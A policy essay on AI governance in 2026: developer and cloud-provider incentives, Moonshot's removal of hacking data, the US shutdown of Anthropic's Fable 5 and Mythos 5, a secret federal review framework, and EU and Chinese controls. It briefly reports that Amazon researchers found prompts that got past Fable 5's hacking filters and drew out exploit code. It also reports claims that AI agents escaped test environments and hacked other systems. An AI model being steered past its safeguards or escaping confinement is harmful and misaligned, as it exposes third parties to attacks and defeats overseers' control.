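Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but he thinks companies can also compete to be more careful. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This may work for practices that cost little, but competition for staff seems less likely to make a company keep a safeguard that is losing it a large share of its customers.

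### What cloud companies gain by serving everyone

Compute providers have made fewer promises than developers, and have less reason to restrict powerful models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to Chinese open-weight models through their cloud services. They therefore earn money from models they did not train, and they depend less on OpenAI and Anthropic if their customers have other models to choose from. Those two developers have the opposite interest, because cheaper Chinese models put pressure on their prices. The New York Times reported that both were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, although OpenAI had signed the letter in defence of open weights.

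The cost of acting responsibly depends on the size of the customer. At $3 per chip per hour, a start-up that rents 20,000 chips for 90 days pays about $130 million. The provider can easily afford to investigate such a customer, but it loses a great deal by refusing. With small customers, the main expense is the checking. Suppose 10,000 customers each rent one server, one of them is a criminal group, and a proper check costs $200 per customer. The provider would spend $2 million to find and turn away a customer who pays about $17,000 a month. Most of the harm it prevented would have fallen on other people, and a competitor that skipped the checks could charge less. Providers are therefore unlikely to check small customers thoroughly unless the law requires all of them to.

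Cloud companies sometimes refuse a government. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft gave up some revenue but kept its other work for Israel's defence ministry. According to The Guardian, the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Public exposure had made it embarrassing for Microsoft to keep that customer, but an unknown company renting a few servers would rarely attract such attention.

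A single provider can have many interests. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, rents computers to it, and has joined Project Glasswing. On 1 December 2026, it also published the weights of its own model, Ergo. Amazon can earn money by renting servers to customers who run Ergo, but those customers can also rent from its competitors.

Ergo probably added little to what reckless actors could already do. On Raschka's index of general ability, it scored 323 on 3 December, below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337. The index doesn't measure how dangerous Ergo's hacking or biology skills are. Amazon has not yet faced the harder decision of whether to publish a model better than any that people can already download.

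### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that intends to publish its weights can still try to keep the model from learning a dangerous skill. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

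The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but its predecessor had failed 67% of the time. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement between the two models and released a model that kept the rest. Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming and the ability to carry out long tasks, and Moonshot had strong commercial reasons to keep improving both. A developer could probably remove much more hacking ability only by making the model worse at work that customers pay for.

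Moonshot's restraint made its model less attractive to some security professionals, who would have preferred the stronger version. But Moonshot lost little, since K3.1 Pro still led all open-weight models on Raschka's index a month after its release. Moonshot may also have wanted to reassure the US government, which had threatened sanctions in July over distillation. Attackers who found K3.1 Pro too weak could use GLM-5.3, which had been available for two months, or try to train the missing knowledge back into K3.1 Pro.

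## Who controls the gatekeepers

Developers like Moonshot and Anthropic can decide what to withhold only as long as their governments let them. In 2026 the US government pushed Anthropic in opposite directions. In March the Pentagon punished it for refusing to drop two limits on military use of its models, and in June the Commerce Department made it withdraw its two newest models.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

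Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. Within two days, Amazon researchers had found prompts that got past some of Fable 5's filters against hacking requests, and Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did, adding that he was worried about every company's frontier models.

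The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Amodei at President Trump's direction. A person close to Anthropic said the government gave the company 90 minutes. Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required government approval before Anthropic could offer either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei told Lutnick that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

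Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had offered to hundreds of millions of people, was withdrawn in less than five hours. This was possible only because the model was closed. The control that lets a developer cut off a reckless customer also lets a government cut off every customer by giving an order to one company.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where CAISI and the NSA rejected its first fixes as inadequate. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research. *US lifts restrictions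 on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

The shutdown may have prevented very little harm. Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic says that every model it tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside security experts also told the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. Officials said they had run their own tests and maintained that the technique unlocked dangerous abilities.

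The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US rules treat giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights or code. The Commerce Department had previously classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that customers can copy a model's abilities by distilling its answers, but the rules have not treated the mere possibility of extracting a technology as a release of it. Lutnick's letter also cited a regulation on military intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia and China, yet applied to foreigners of every nationality. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but Anthropic had complied on the first evening, so the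 order took full effect even though it might not have survived in court.

### Competing accounts of the motive

David Sacks, who still advised the White House, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly after he refused. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A person close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

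Some officials had wanted controls before Amazon found the flaw. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, for access to Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. It also reported that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's warning gave officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had used Amazon's technique, but Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the evidence for this was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

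Others saw the order as revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself, writing that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release" (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

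OpenAI's experience two weeks later suggests that revenge was not the whole explanation. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and gave officials their names. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned an open launch and called the restricted launch "bad news". By 8 July the administration had approved a broad release. The government had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI but was still willing to hold it back. It did treat OpenAI more gently, making a request before release instead of setting a 90-minute deadline afterwards. The difference may reflect the timing of the two cases, OpenAI's better relations with the White House, or what OpenAI had learned from Anthropic's shutdown.

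### A voluntary review with secret rules

Ten days before the shutdown, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of the most capable models:

- Agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".
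- Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- Developers and the government choose those partners together.

The public could wait longer than 30 days for access to a model. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or specify how long partners may have a model to themselves. A developer and the government could agree to restrict a model to trusted partners indefinitely. The order does rule out any reading of it that authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

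The administration said on 3 August that the framework was finished. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. The next day, more than ten companies sent representatives to the White House to go through the framework. 高 (2026) adds in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that the framework covers only closed models. Officials told the companies that the government would not test open-weight models in this round.

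*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on 13 October, describes the review framework as still secret. The government has a reason to hide the tests themselves, because developers could train their models to pass them, but it could still publish the timetable, the criteria for choosing partners and a way to appeal. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies that have read the rules are large, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Smaller developers that haven't seen the rules can't prepare for the review.

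Adam Conner, who directs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that several government steps together created a de facto licence, though none did so alone. The government now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it first and approves its general release. It has also shown what can happen to a company that resists. Conner thinks OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's fate in mind. The R Street Institute, which usually favours free markets, likewise described the June directive as the mandatory approval system that the executive order had disclaimed.

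Sacks's account supports Conner's more strongly than Anthropic's account does. If the administration asked Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 and imposed export controls because he refused, then the request was not voluntary in practice. A formal licensing law would at least tell companies what they had to prove and let them appeal, neither of which they can be sure of under the present arrangement.

Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but he wants Congress to define that power, with compulsory disclosure and court review. His main fear is political abuse. He imagines the government secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while excluding the Democratic National Committee, or holding back one company's model while a competitor with ties to the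 president's family releases its own. Both cases are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to discover a real one if the rules were secret.

Other critics think the order is too weak. A June article in Just Security praised the plan for government tests as a sturdy foundation for reviewing frontier models, but called it regrettable that the administration would not make the review binding.

### Why Washington shelved restrictions on Chinese models

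The administration found it much harder to act against a model it could not switch off. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, after officials had accused the company of distillation and threatened sanctions.

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its trade blacklist. The White House also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped both plans. By July 2026 some of them had left, and Kimi K3 strengthened the case of officials who saw Chinese AI mainly as a security threat.

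This time White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick discussed sanctions, the blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic argued for restrictions on Chinese competitors on national security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would use such rules to lock in their market position, and organised against the restrictions. Their public campaign included the open-weight letter of 24 July. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the fight was mostly about money and market power.

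The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. It also had a diplomatic reason to wait, since Xi Jinping was due to visit in September, and industry officials expected no hard measures before then. Since the visit, the main American moves against Chinese AI have concerned chips. They include the November rule on remote access to data centres and the bills that Congress may attach to the defence budget.

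Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every capable model, foreign or domestic, should pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before anyone may sell it in the United States. That would be fairer than a ban based on nationality and would give Chinese developers a reason to add safeguards. But, like a ban, it would not stop an attacker from downloading the weights.

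The American government has so far used its strongest powers on closed American models, whose developers already filter requests and close accounts. Neither the June order nor the August framework covers open-weight models, which have the weakest safeguards. The difference comes more from how each kind of model reaches its users than from any judgement about which is more dangerous.

### What Brussels and Beijing can do

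The European Union's powers come from a published law. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could, from the 2nd of that month, evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

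The Commission can't repeal the AI Act by itself, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. This makes European policy slower to change than an American president's, though not necessarily clearer. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, because their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which would put such tests outside the Commission's authority. If the Commission restricted a model, it would protect Europeans only from the version sold in Europe.

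China already requires developers to submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it meets the state's content rules before they offer it to the Chinese public. This shows how firmly a government can control deployment at home, but the rules are mainly a tool of censorship, so meeting them doesn't show that a model is safe.

On 16 October China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but would not cover foreigners' use of it through a website, app or programming interface. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent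 misuse.

The exemption means that the controls would not affect GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. For new models, even a simplified licence would give officials a chance to refuse. Chinese developers have published most of the open-weight models closest to the frontier, so Beijing could probably lengthen the lag more than any American regulator could, but it has shown little sign of wanting to. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the draft appeared, and open models help Chinese companies win users abroad. Beijing might be more willing to restrict a model that could help someone attack China.

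### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, it said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In November, the second part of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* set out what such a law might contain. The law would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases. The law would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days after each much stronger model.

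This goes well beyond the pre-release testing he requested in July. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, which neither customers nor cloud companies can easily control. Its provision allowing officials to block training is also the closest to what Barnett wants, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Some parts fit that description better than others. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost roughly the same whatever a developer's revenue, so they would burden a new competitor more than Anthropic. A compulsory wait would first delay whoever had the strongest model, which in late 2026 was arguably Anthropic. The largest developers also want different laws. According to 高, OpenAI wants federal rules to replace state rules, Anthropic opposes this unless the federal rules are at least as strong,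 and Google proposes an independent body that the industry would support and the government would oversee.

Companies can capture an informal system too. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that large companies confident of their influence may gain more from shaping how officials use their discretion than from a comprehensive law. Under Executive Order 14409, the companies help design the rules and choose who gets early access, with no public record of what they asked for. Defeating Amodei's bill would leave that arrangement in place. A statute would at least let competitors read its thresholds and exemptions and argue about whom they favour.

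### Whether state backing makes a gate last

A company acting alone can't stop a reckless customer it refuses from going to a competitor, but a law can if it requires the same safeguard of every developer in the country. Developers would then have less need for clauses that let them relax their safeguards when a competitor does. A legal duty also has more authority, since people who would object to Anthropic choosing who gets a model may accept the same choice from an elected legislature.

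American controls on AI have rested mostly on presidential power, and few have lasted long. Biden's executive order survived for about 15 months. Four months after Biden's officials issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. The same president can also change course. As Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts, Trump first declined to sign an order on AI safety because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, then signed a weaker one that ruled out mandatory licensing. Within two weeks, his administration had imposed the export controls. Rules like these are unreliable for companies that must plan years ahead and for anyone who hopes they will keep dangerous models out of reach.

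An act of Congress would be harder to repeal. Statutory controls on encryption and nuclear technology lasted for decades. But controls that last longer can also be abused for longer. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that even a well-designed regulatory chokepoint will "inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration. "Inevitably" is too strong, since some licensing agencies have worked tolerably well under governments of both parties. These agencies usually have to publish their criteria, give reasons for their decisions and defend them in court, none of which the administration did voluntarily in June.

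The comparison with political parties implied that people would attack the gatekeepers' right to decide until the rules changed. In the parties, the power to decide moved towards the public after 1968. In 2026, power over AI deployment began to move to a handful of officials instead. They took control of Fable 5, and for 18 days they were much stricter than the company had been.

Every use of this power also gives foreigners a reason to look for models that the US government can't switch off. After the June shutdown, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option", and French and British politicians called for AI that their own countries control. Ball told Axios that the order had undercut the administration's own programme to promote American AI abroad (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)). Few countries can build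 a frontier model, so most who want independence will probably turn to open-weight models. European banks made a similar choice in the 1990s when they bought German encryption.
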